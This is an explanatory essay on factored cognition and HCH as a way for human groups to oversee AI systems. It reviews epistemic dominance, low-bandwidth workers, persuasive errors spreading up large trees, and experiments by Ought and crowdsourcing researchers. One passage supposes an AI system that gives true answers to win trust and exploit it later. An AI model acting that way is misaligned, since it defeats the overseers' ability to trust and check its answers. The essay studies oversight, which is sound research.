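The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and others have since proved nearly all of them. A friend once read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Which house is it, and how long is the street? Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to his mind.

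Alex Zhu used Ramanujan as a test case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. The title refers to epistemic dominance, a standard Christiano proposed in *Towards formalizing universality* for deciding whether a group of limited workers knows enough to supervise a given computation, such as an AI system. The first step is to ascribe beliefs to the computation by working out what it would have to believe to behave as it does. For example, one might infer from a chess program's moves that it treats a pawn as worth about three moves.

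The group *epistemically dominates* the computation, from some person's point of view, if that person would go by the group's answer to any question even after learning what the computation believes. Suppose the group gives a conjecture a 60% chance of being true, while the behaviour of a theorem-proving program implies 95%. If the group dominates the program, a person who knows both figures should still say 60%. In symbols,

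𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)],

where 𝔼 stands for the person's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the group's and 𝔼² for the computation's. X can be any bounded quantity, and Φ any sufficiently simple fact about the two sets of beliefs. A way of organising workers is *ascription universal* if it dominates every computation in this sense, given resources that depend on how complex the computation is. The person then has no reason to expect an AI system to trick the group by using something the group doesn't know.

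Zhu started from the premise that a universal HCH would have to dominate a theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. He took this to mean that HCH must be able to check Ramanujan's theorems and also reproduce the insights behind them, though he wasn't sure he had understood the requirement. HCH works by breaking reasoning into explicit verbal steps. Mathematicians have used such steps to prove most of Ramanujan's claims, but as far as Zhu knew, none of them has come to think like him. He therefore saw no reason to expect explicit steps to replace Ramanujan's intuition.

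A commenter on Zhu's post worried that HCH might need too many steps to match the prover, because it would probably have to work out why the prover works and then reason in the same way. Christiano had assumed that a group could dominate any N-step computation using kN steps, where k is some modest constant. With N = 1,000 and k = 10, that would be 10,000 steps. But the commenter pointed out that understanding an opaque algorithm may require whole new theories, and the number of steps needed might then grow faster than any polynomial in N. If it grew like 2ᴺ, the same computation would need a 302-digit number of steps. The group could instead reject any program it can't understand within kN steps, which would be safer but might rule out the best program available for doing mathematics.

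Christiano replied that the group is allowed to trust an intuition because it works. If workers have checked 1,000 of Ramanujan's hunches and found 980 correct, they can reasonably rely on the next one without knowing how he got it. Such a record is not enough if the same intuition also implies things that nobody can check, or if the source is an AI system that gives true answers to win trust and exploit it later. In those cases the group has to understand how the answers are produced.

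*Towards formalizing universality* describes how workers might do this for a program that reasons from hidden assumptions, such as that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying. The workers follow the program's deductions one at a time and measure how well the results fit Bob's past behavior. If the fit is good, they have the same grounds for believing the assumption as the program's designer has for trusting the program. But this works only if the workers can see the deductions, and a trained neural network doesn't list them. Christiano expected none of the practical systems he considered to be universal without some additional mechanism.

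Ramanujan may also be a poor example of thinking that is hidden from the thinker. If the house in the puzzle is number x on a street of n houses, the condition simplifies to n(n + 1) = 2x², or (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1. This is a Pell equation, and the standard way to solve one is with continued fractions. The continued fraction for √8 leads to house 204 on a street of 288. A mathematician who had spent years on continued fractions could plausibly see this within a minute, and a group of workers could check each line of the algebra separately. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks that Ramanujan filled before he moved to Cambridge, believes that Ramanujan worked everything out step by step.

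The Ramanujan case suggests that finding an idea can take a group far more work than checking it. It doesn't show that any problem is impossible to split. If anything, the later proofs are evidence that explicit steps can eventually reach the same results.

### Skills that need the whole sentence

A worker with 15 minutes can read a few pages, but William Saunders pointed out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that Christiano's plan seemed to need workers who take in much less. A high-bandwidth worker looks at as much of the material as time allows, while a low-bandwidth worker receives inputs only from a fixed, fairly small set and passes everything else along unread.

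The narrow version is meant to make the tree secure. Some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, might corrupt a worker, who could then pass the same text on to others. If the set of possible inputs is small, people have some hope of checking that none of them would corrupt a worker. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. Saunders calculated that this range corresponds to 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or a greyscale image of 6 to 24 pixels. Ought's limit of 400 characters allows nearly 70 words, so even its trials gave workers larger inputs than the security argument calls for.

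Saunders also noticed that a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth worker, because someone could write down in advance what the worker would do with each input. Filling in a table with 10⁸ entries would take about 800 years of full-time work at a minute per entry, but the table would then contain everything the worker can contribute. Anyone who doubts that copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could.

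Translation shows what might be lost when a problem is split. A worker who sees only the first eight words of the German sentence "Er brachte seine Frau nach zwanzig Jahren Ehe in ihrem Haus am See um" will think that a man took his wife somewhere after twenty years of marriage. The last word, "um", is part of the verb and changes its meaning from "took" to "murdered". A translator who sees the whole sentence avoids this mistake. She also chooses between "murdered", "killed" and "did away with" from the tone of the page, and might not be able to explain how.

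In the argument from tacit skill, a translator who learned her skill from whole sentences and pages can use it only when she has whole sentences and pages in front of her. If every input is a few words long, she can't use it, and she can't write it down for the others because she doesn't know what it consists of. The group therefore loses the skill, however many copies of her it contains. Christiano concedes in *Towards formalizing universality* that limiting people's inputs removes know-how they can use only on larger ones, so a group of such workers can't be universal from the point of view of someone who still has that know-how.

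Christiano answers that the group can regain the ability in another way. Its members could work from a grammar book, where they would learn to look for a stray "um" at the end of a German sentence. They could search thousands of earlier translations for the word that usually fits, instead of relying on a translator's memory. They could also consult outside translators and work out how far to trust them. Christiano expected that, for some tasks, the result would be worse than a good translator's work.

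Christiano had also tried something similar with pictures. Two debaters argue about what an image shows, and the judge can't see it. For example, one debater says that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other objects, the first supports this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at. Christiano had played three rounds when he described the game, and believed that the honest player could win quite easily.

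Three informal rounds are encouraging but aren't much evidence. The debaters could see the whole picture when deciding what to claim, so only the judge was working with low bandwidth. Christiano thought a group could run the same tree of claims in reverse and classify the picture from its pixels. That would be harder, because no one who had seen the whole picture could suggest what to look for, such as ears.

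Of the arguments in this section, this one comes closest to a proof of impossibility, but it proves only that a group exchanging short messages, however they are arranged, cannot use skill that works only on long inputs. The group may still be able to do the task without that skill, but it would need explicit methods good enough to replace it, and these are hard to find. Saunders observed that a model trained on such a group would learn explicit reasoning that people had designed, rather than learning to reason as people do.

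### Persuasive mistakes in a large tree

Suppose one of the workers reading the novel about Clara misunderstands a line about medicine in a teacup and reports that Clara is poisoning Edmund. She believes this, and adds that everyone should read the rest of the book in this light. The worker who merges her report with nine others can pass on only one finding. The others concern a letter, a dinner and the weather, so he passes on the claim about poisoning, and the worker above him does the same.

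John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described how this could happen throughout HCH. A worker far down the tree ignores the question and replies with an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument convinces the next worker, they pass the message up, whether or not it is true. A bigger tree produces more such messages, and they compete for attention on the way up, so those that reach the top are the most persuasive of an enormous number. Wentworth also pointed to the record of companies and bureaucracies, where people's interests differ. But this mechanism can work even if nobody is selfish, as long as workers forward what convinces them and some false messages are very convincing.

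A small model shows how strong the effect might be. The top worker has ten assistants, each of whom has ten, and so on down six levels to a million workers at the bottom. Everyone in between reads ten reports and forwards the one that seems most important. A report from the bottom reaches the top only if five workers in a row choose it, so an ordinary report has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. Suppose that one bottom worker in 10,000 sends an alarming mistake, and that anyone who sees such a mistake forwards it nine times out of ten. If it doesn't compete with another mistake, its chance of reaching the top is 0.9⁵, or 59%. About 100 bottom workers send such mistakes, roughly ten under each of the top worker's assistants, so about nine of the ten reports that the top worker reads will be false.

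In his replies under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano listed selection among ideas spreading through the tree as one of the pressures that could make the tree go wrong. He said he was struggling with this problem but saw plausible ways to deal with it. Taking a majority vote among three workers wouldn't help much, because a message that persuades one is likely to persuade the other two.

The most promising reply is that workers would filter out such messages if they frequently tested claims by experiment before passing them on. For a novel, they would check the relevant page. In the model, if each worker's check catches nine out of ten alarming mistakes, the chance that a worker forwards one falls from 90% to 9%, slightly below the chance for an ordinary report. But this assumes that the checks fail independently. If one mistake in ten is misleading enough to pass every check, about ten of them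 remain in the tree, and around four of the top worker's ten reports are still false.

Wentworth agreed that he would be a lot more optimistic about a group that could run experiments. He thought copies of himself might succeed even without experiments, since they would be looking out for this problem. But he distrusted this view because most people probably think the same about copies of themselves. He also expected people to tend to avoid tests that might prove them wrong, even in a group with no reason to cheat.

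Selection of this kind makes large trees less reliable, but it doesn't make any problem impossible to split. A group has to spend part of its effort on checks, and if it doesn't, it may do worse with more workers. How much this matters depends on whether claims can be checked quickly. A worker can reread the line about the teacup in a minute, but no single page can settle whether Clara is deceiving herself about Edmund.

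## Experiments in which people divided up a problem

Christiano had suggested that he and Yudkowsky find some simple tasks and try them. Ought began running such trials with volunteers in the autumn of 2018. By then, crowdsourcing researchers, who pay strangers on the internet to do small pieces of larger jobs, had spent most of a decade on similar experiments, usually with a practical aim such as shortening an essay. In both kinds of experiment, the groups made some progress but usually needed much more labour than one person would have needed.

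### Reading questions in ninety-second pieces

Ought's web app Mosaic showed each worker one question at a time. The worker could answer it or write subquestions for other people. Every question had a time budget, and a worker could pass some of it on to the subquestions. The staff had planned to have a person assign the work, but this was harder than they expected, so they wrote a program to do it.

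Over two months, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Six sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and six had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per subtask. SAT passages at that time had 500 to 750 words, so a participant could read perhaps half of one in 90 seconds, with no time left to think about the question.

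One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes. The group needed at least one to two hours, so splitting the work made it roughly 6 to 24 times slower. Some of this delay is unavoidable. Suppose the passage has six paragraphs and the question is why the author mentions a railway. The top worker asks six people what their paragraph says about the railway, and asks a seventh to compare the replies with the possible answers. Including the top worker's turns at the beginning and end, this takes nine turns of 90 seconds, or 13.5 minutes, even if nobody makes a mistake. If one reply is unhelpful, someone has to notice, write a better question and wait for another answer.

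Participants finished few of the questions they attempted because sessions lasted only an hour. Ought therefore added "oracles", people with the whole text and unlimited time who answer the less interesting subquestions. For example, a group can clearly find out what "sanguine" means, so an oracle can answer that at once. The other participants then spend their hour on subquestions they might be unable to answer, such as how to judge the author's tone from fragments. But an oracle's answer may reflect an understanding of the whole text that a limited worker wouldn't have, so a group that succeeds with oracles might still fail without them.

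The staff came to prefer a 400-character limit, which lets a worker see about a tenth of an SAT passage, with no time limit. This is a stricter test of whether understanding can pass through short messages. It is also fairer, because a worker can't fail for lack of time.

Some of the trouble came from how people worked together. For instance, participants never agreed on whether a worker should use up the whole time budget or return the part they couldn't use well. Ought decided that it needed a lasting team that could get better at splitting questions. It concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The staff were confident that participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time, but doubted that these trials had reached the hardest part of the problem. They described the sessions as exploratory, meant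 mainly to teach them how to run better ones.

### Ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

The idea for Ought's other experiment came from Buck Shlegeris, who thought Christiano's proposal could be turned into a game. A player gets a hard programming problem, works on it for ten minutes, and emails notes to the next player, who does the same. His example problem was to find the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes. He gave himself a 75% chance of solving this alone in five hours.

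Before anyone had played, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah predicted that ten-minute turns would make this problem more than 50 times slower to solve, requiring over 250 hours of work by 1,500 players. He suspected they would never solve it unless one of them could do so in a single turn. Shah was more hopeful about problems that take 45 minutes. He could imagine the fifth player ignoring everyone's notes and working out a method, which later players would turn into code.

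Ben Goldhaber ran the game for Ought from September to November 2018, under the name Relay. He used problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem in the experiment. In Relay, players shared a code editor and a document for notes, and each left after ten minutes.

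Everyone who played Relay could see the original problem, so the game tested whether people can quickly pick up a stranger's work, but not whether they can contribute without knowing what the work is for.

Ought reported in 2018 that 98 users made 281 attempts on 40 problems in about 47 hours. Goldhaber and his collaborator Owain Evans gave the figures as 103 programmers and 48 hours in their 2020 write-up. In both accounts, the players solved four of the 40 problems.

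The success rate was only 10%, but most problems got very little time. Players made 281 attempts on 40 problems, an average of seven ten-minute turns, or 70 minutes, per problem. If each player spent four minutes of a turn reading, only 42 minutes were left for new work. Many problems therefore got no more useful time than a lone player might have needed, and 15 of the 40 got fewer than five turns. Players solved "Prize Strings" in three turns. On "A Scoop of Blancmange", they made 13 attempts and came within one hundred-millionth of the answer, which still counted as a failure.

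The longest chain failed even though its 41 players spent nearly seven hours on their problem, which was about pandigital step numbers. Neighbouring digits in a step number always differ by one, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The smallest number with both properties is 9876543210. The players' program recorded which digits a number contained, but a bug in one line made it skip the first digit. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and it would make the program reject 9876543210 because the 9 was never recorded.

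Ten minutes was too short to understand the problem, read the code and find the faulty line. A small test would have revealed the bug quickly, because there is exactly one pandigital step number with ten digits or fewer and the faulty program would have counted none. After the experiment, Ought recommended, among other strategies, writing such tests for each part of a problem, which lets later players check code they have no time to understand.

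Good notes also mattered. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. On some problems, reading took the whole ten minutes. The same participant made the most progress when earlier players had left a task that didn't require understanding the whole problem. In one case the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for.

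Some players spent their turns tidying the notes instead of writing code. They crossed out dead ends and added labels in square brackets to show the next player what to skip. The editors in Scott Alexander's story about alchemists do the same job, making a body of knowledge faster to learn. Ought found that people needed several attempts to get used to helping the next player instead of trying to make as much progress as they could themselves.

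### The dispute over Relay

John Wentworth, who had warned about persuasive mistakes in HCH, considers Relay a clear failure and says that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people should have expected it. A participant told him that players spent their turns catching up and repeated one another's work, until eventually one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Supposedly it was usually the same person. (Wentworth remembered the turns as lasting five minutes, though he said he wasn't sure.)

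That account suggests Relay is a bad way to share work, but it also makes Relay look like a poor test of splitting problems. If one player can solve a problem in a single turn, the problem didn't need splitting. The players' abilities also varied widely, and some couldn't have solved these problems even alone with unlimited time. When a chain of such players fails, it's hard to say whether splitting was the cause.

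Goldhaber and Evans drew a much weaker conclusion than Wentworth. They thought inexperienced players taking turns were probably less efficient than one person working alone, and said "probably" because they hadn't compared the two rigorously. Goldhaber later added that the failures might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software, and that he didn't think people could conclude much from them about factored cognition in general.

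Their caution seems only partly right to me. The results support Wentworth's claim that strangers taking ten-minute turns waste a lot of effort, but we can't tell from the data how much of that waste would remain among skilled players who had practised together.

The size of that waste matters because Shah argues that small human trials can fail even if far larger trees would work. He doesn't expect a small group of people to solve hard textbook exercises this way without additional tricks. But if each agent in iterated amplification can ask two subquestions, then after 100 rounds of training the model approximates a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Such a tree could use strategies that require more members than any human group has. Copies of one model could also share a single set of working rules, whereas a human organisation has to teach its rules to every new member.

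Wentworth accepted the point about shared rules, but said that supporters should then test elaborate rules on people now. The argument from size did not persuade him. He said that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that someone could defend almost any idea by claiming that things will change at an enormous scale.

Part of this disagreement is testable. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a small group at least slightly outperforms one person with 15 minutes, a medium group outperforms a small one, and so on. An experimenter could test the first few steps by giving the same problems to groups of 1, 5, 25 and 125 people. Relay doesn't provide this test, because the length of its chains depended mostly on which problems players happened to choose and how soon they finished.

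### Crowds that edit and write

Researchers in crowdsourcing had already found ways to get decent work from people who spend only a minute or two on it. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a word processor that sends paragraphs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each. The paper reports, as a rule of thumb, that about 30% of the results of open-ended tasks are poor. One worker who was asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes corrected a single letter. Another, asked to reword a phrase, replaced one adjective with a string of ten.

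The Find-Fix-Verify method splits editing into three stages. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers first mark passages that could be shorter, and the program keeps any passage that at least two workers marked. Five other workers then rewrite each passage, and five more vote to remove rewrites that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Different workers do the finding and the fixing because a lazy worker who did both would choose the easiest mistake.

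On five test documents, this process cut the text to 78–90% of its original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. The shortest document, a 272-word blog post, took 158 workers. The proofreading version found 33 of 49 errors in another set of texts, while Microsoft Word's checker found 15. The proofreading version also found a grammatical mistake in the paper about Soylent that eight authors and six reviewers had missed.

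The voting stage was less reliable than these results suggest. Of 126 suggested ways to shorten a passage, 37 (29%) were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of those along with 15 good ones, so 20% of the remaining suggestions were still ungrammatical. They let through about half of the bad edits even though everything they needed was on the screen. Bernstein and colleagues thought workers were better at judging edits than at writing them, which may still be true.

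One failure came directly from dividing up the work. A technical sentence described two groups of bits, each followed by its name in brackets. One worker shortened it by cutting a name and keeping the description, while another cut a description and kept the name. Each edit was reasonable, but together they made the sentence inconsistent. This happened because the workers couldn't see each other's edits, not because of the context limit, since both could read the entire paragraph.

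Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried a larger job in 2011 with a system called CrowdForge. One worker wrote an outline for an article about New York City. For each heading, several others collected one fact each, and another worker turned those facts into a paragraph. The program then joined the paragraphs. The researchers made five articles this way, each from about 36 subtasks, at an average cost of $3.26 per article. For comparison, they paid eight people $3.05 each to write an article alone.

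Fifteen raters scored each article out of five. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, while an article on the city from the Simple English Wikipedia got 3.95. The group articles were also longer and varied less in quality. Thirteen articles are only modest evidence, but this is one of the few cases in which a divided group beat individuals who received the same pay. The task was also unusually easy to split. A paragraph about the subway doesn't depend on one about the city's history, so the workers writing them didn't have to understand the whole article. Only the outline covered the whole article, and when one worker wrote a bad one, it spoiled everything that followed.

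CrowdForge fixed the order of the stages in advance, whereas Turkomatic (2012) let workers decide how to split a job and then how to split the pieces. The workers could do the pieces, but the method worked only partly when they planned alone. The results improved substantially when the person who had posted the job, and knew what it was for, corrected the plan.

Splitting a task can help even when one person does all the pieces. In 2015, Justin Cheng and colleagues compared whole arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks with the same tasks split into small steps. The small steps took longer overall but led to better work, and people coped better with interruptions. These tasks have obvious steps, however. Two years later, Daniela Retelny and colleagues studied six online teams, with 22 workers in all, building web projects according to a fixed plan. The plans helped the teams coordinate,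 but often kept them from adapting when the work didn't go as the planner expected.

### Finding the important scenes in an unread story

Unlike these groups, the Mechanical Turk workers in *Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) had to understand a long text that none of them had read. They rated the importance of each scene in a 104-minute film and each passage in a 4,193-word short story, although most of them saw only a small part.

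The story, *Hard Feelings* by Barbara D'Amato, is a good test because its plot depends on details from different parts of the text. Two police officers, Figueroa and Bennis, find a man lying in a burning apartment. Figueroa says he was cold and already dead, but Bennis says he was still warm, so their superiors suspect she left him to die. At the end, Figueroa explains the contradiction. Bennis's hands were cold because he had just put out another man's burning clothes with snow, so the body felt warm to him. Figueroa had been feeling her way along a hot wall, so it felt cold to her. A worker who sees only the passage with the snow has no reason to think the snow matters.

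Verroios and Bernstein divided the story into 29 passages of about 145 words each. Workers at the bottom of the tree each read a group of four passages and wrote a summary, with four workers assigned to each group. Workers one level up voted for the best summary of each group, then combined the summaries of three groups into one. They could also look at one passage from each group, which earlier workers had picked as typical. This continued until a single summary covered the whole story.

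New workers then went back down the tree. Someone rating a group of passages first read the summary of the whole story, then the summaries on the way down to that group. They described the most important event in each part and rated the part from 1 to 7. Describing the event forced them to read the summaries and kept them from rating a part by the length of its summary.

The program adjusted the ratings because a worker who saw only a dull subplot might give its best scene a 7. It capped each part's score at the score of the larger part it belonged to. For example, if a group of scenes had a score of 0.5 and a worker rated its three scenes 3, 3 and 6, the program divided each rating by the worker's highest, 6, and multiplied by 0.5. The scenes then got 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

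To judge the results, Verroios and Bernstein paid four experienced freelancers to read the story and watch the film, and used the average of their scene rankings as the standard. They also had Mechanical Turk workers rate scenes after seeing only four in a row, or after seeing everything. The context tree picked out the film's most important scenes three to four times as accurately as workers who had seen only four, as long as it had to choose eight or fewer. The gain for the story was smaller, about 50% on average. When choosing more than a few scenes, the tree did nearly as well as workers who had seen everything.

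The tree compared less favourably with the workers who had read everything on the six most important passages of the story, where the difference between them was statistically significant. For the film, it wasn't. In the example ranking that Verroios and Bernstein printed, three of the tree's top five passages were also in the freelancers' top five, including the snow, the hot wall and the scene in which Figueroa explains them.

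The workers in the tree had thus identified two distant clues as important, which the thirty readers of Clara's novel failed to do with the tin box. But D'Amato's ending made this easier. Figueroa mentions the snow and the hot wall together, so workers who read that passage could put the solution in their summary, whereas Clara never explains why she won't sell the house. The two clues also come from scenes in which people are on fire or trapped by smoke, and workers might have rated those scenes highly without understanding the mystery.

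The pass back down the tree would still help with Clara if the top summary mentioned the buyer's plan for the garden. The worker with chunk 4 would then see why the box matters and could rate that scene highly. But the top worker would learn about the box only through another pass up the tree, which the context tree doesn't include.

To test how much the second pass added, Verroios and Bernstein gave some workers only the summary of the whole work before they rated individual scenes. This worked about as well as the full method for the story, because the summary had room for nearly every important event, but much worse for the film. The top summary of a longer work leaves more out, so a novel would probably depend on the second pass even more than the film did.

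The tree was expensive, as the amounts paid for the ratings show:

| Who rated the scenes | Story | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw four scenes each | $22 | $60 |
| Workers who saw everything | $40 | $80 |
| Experienced freelancers who saw everything | $80 | $160 |
| Workers in a context tree | $70 | $210 |

For the film, then, it would have been cheaper to hire the experts. Verroios and Bernstein also estimated the cost for works of other lengths. Suppose there are *n* scenes of *T* minutes each, *r* workers do every subtask, and each summary combines *b* parts. The levels above the scenes then contain (n − 1)/(b − 1) summaries in total. Workers go through all the scenes twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. They also spend about three scenes' worth of time on each summary: one to look at a typical scene, one to read and write on the way up, and one to rate on the way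 down. The total time is

T × r × [2n + 3(n − 1)/(b − 1)].

For 30 three-minute scenes, with four workers per subtask and three parts per summary, the tree takes 1,242 minutes of work, or nearly 21 hours. Four people watching every scene would take six hours in total, so the tree takes about three and a half times as much work. This ratio hardly changes as the number of scenes grows. For a novel in thirty chunks, showing every pair of chunks to somebody would take far more work, with 29 times as much reading as the novel itself. Although the tree takes more work than having four people watch everything, no single worker needs much time, and many can work at once.

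The task was easier than answering a question about a novel for three reasons. Someone who knew the story gave the workers a list of characters' names so that they wouldn't call the same person by two names. The story takes less than half an hour to read. And ratings are numbers, so a program can average them, which it can't do with explanations of Clara's behaviour.

Verroios and Bernstein also used a context tree on a puzzle of 462,400 words in a square grid. Some of the words form sequences, such as "horse, dog, cat, giraffe", and the positions of these words draw a letter or number. The letters and numbers form sequences of their own, whose positions draw a picture of a tennis player. After the workers had gone up the tree, much of the player's racket and torso was missing. Once they knew roughly what the picture showed, they went back down and recovered many of the missing parts. This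 shows that a rough idea of the whole can help people correct mistakes in the parts. Nobody had to work out how to split this puzzle, though, since its designers had built it in layers.

### Facts that only one member knows

A group may fail to pool what its members know even without limits on time and messages. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate clearly had more good qualities than the others. When every student received all the information, 83% of the groups chose this candidate. When Stasser and Titus divided the information so that many of the candidate's good qualities were known to only some of the students, just 18% did, even though each group as a whole still had all the information and could discuss it freely.

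Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. In a simple version, three people choose between Alice and Bob. Everyone knows the same four good things about Bob. There are six good things about Alice, but each person knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each person therefore starts out preferring Bob by four to two, although the group's combined knowledge favours Alice by six to four. They then tend to talk about what they all know, and when someone mentions one of Bob's strengths, everyone else agrees.

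In a hidden-profile experiment, a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that different members hold. Li Lu and colleagues combined the results of 65 such studies in 2012. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also spent far more of their discussion on facts everybody knew than on facts only one member knew.

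Factored cognition might avoid some of this. The students had formed a preference before they talked, and nobody made them list everything they knew. A top worker can ask for a complete list of facts about each candidate, and the workers who supply it don't need to be told there is an election. Each list would fit in a single message, since there are only six facts about Alice.

Edmund's gifts are harder to deal with because only one worker reads about each oddly timed gift, while many read Clara's praise. The top worker would also have to suspect Edmund before thinking to ask what he wanted after each gift.

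## Judging claims about a text one step at a time

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking volunteers to produce answers and started asking them to check answers from experts. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons for the change. First, if somebody can already answer a question well, there is no need to rebuild that ability out of small steps. Second, checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Third, any interesting question took an enormous number of subtasks to answer. Experts could fill in most of the tree of subtasks and leave the group only the hardest branches, but if opponents then chose the branch most likely to fail, the exercise would already be close to checking the experts. Fourth, a model that learns by imitating people needs some measure of how bad an imperfect imitation is, whereas a group that picks the better of two answers supplies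 a score directly.

Ought's first version was a game about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two experts who had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to deceive. Neither expert could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave rival answers to each question, and a new judge had to choose between them. One tree of questions ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never reached a verdict. Players also tended to find tactics that were of little use outside this game, so Ought's staff decided to design the strategies themselves. One idea from the game was to have the experts write out the whole argument in advance, in a standard form, and Ought's next experiment worked in much this way.

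### An argument in one to five steps

Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert, in this case an Ought employee, read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or just as sure that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, whether it was true or false. A second expert who had also read the review tried to undermine each step, but only by quoting the review.

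Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal. At depth 2, the main claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim rested on quotations. A depth-2 tree with three subclaims had four steps. In three of them, a judge read one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. In the fourth, a judge read the main claim and the subclaims, assumed the subclaims were true, and estimated how likely the main claim was. No judge saw the review, which could run to 5,000 characters. The design aimed to show each judge only one step of a tree, whereas in debate one judge usually hears the entire argument.

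At least four people judged every step. Ought chose a percentile and a threshold to combine their answers. Suppose four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile is 17.5%, three-quarters of the way from the lowest answer to the next, so the step fails if the threshold is 50%. The 50th percentile is the median, and a low percentile gives more weight to the sceptics.

Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, which accepts the main claim only if every step passes. This rule would be right for a strict logical proof, where a false conclusion requires a false starting point or a step that doesn't follow. But Ought's judges passed steps that were merely likely. If four steps each have an independent 80% chance of being sound, all four are sound only 41% of the time, yet the rule accepts the main claim. The rule can also reject sound arguments. If judges pass a sound step nine times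 in ten, a sound tree of four steps passes only 66% of the time.

### What the judges got right

Ought built trees for 51 reviews and collected enough judgments to analyse 49 of them at every depth. Of these, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. The depth-2 versions had 207 steps in total. Judges gave 2,722 judgments across all three depths.

Without an argument to read, the judges were guessing. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. General knowledge of films therefore can't explain any success they had later.

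Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are in fact true, because accepting a false claim seemed worse than rejecting a true one. It therefore looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall, meaning the share of true claims accepted, while keeping precision above 80%. It did this separately for each depth, after seeing the data. (The first two rows cover all 51 trees.)

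| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The top row shows how choosing settings afterwards can mislead. Judges who knew nothing about the reviews reached perfect precision because Ought could find a setting that accepted only two claims, and both happened to be true. The result at depth 2 is less likely to be luck. If acceptance were unrelated to truth, at least ten of the eleven accepted claims would be true in only about one experiment in 560. But that figure assumes Ought fixed its settings in advance, which it did not, so chance would produce such a result more often.

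Other settings did much worse on the same depth-2 judgments:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The last setting is barely more accurate than rejecting every claim without reading anything, which would give an accuracy of 0.51. The best results came from using the 1st percentile, which makes the combined judgment of a step almost the same as its lowest judgment and so in effect gives the most sceptical judge a veto. This probably worked because the judges were generally too trusting. For most steps their average answer was above 50%, even when the expert had made the claim up. No false claim looked obviously false to every judge, although some true claims looked obviously true to all of them.

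But the more people judge a step, the more likely one of them is to veto it with a very low answer. Ought didn't keep the number of judges per step constant, so some steps may have failed only because more people judged them.

The judges also disagreed widely about individual steps, although each was only a few lines long. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that current methods of scalable oversight assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. The researchers expect that some subtasks will still require judgment and that experts will disagree about them. Splitting a task can still be useful in such cases if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole.

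Ought found no reliable difference between depths 1 and 2. Judges accepted about one more true claim and one fewer false one with the deeper trees, but those judging a main claim also saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal, compared with 200 of each at depth 1. In a depth-1 tree, nobody has divided the argument into steps, and a judge simply reads a few quotations that experts have chosen. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that well-chosen quotations help people who haven't read a text, but poor evidence that splitting the argument into steps adds anything.

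### A claim about high-school activists

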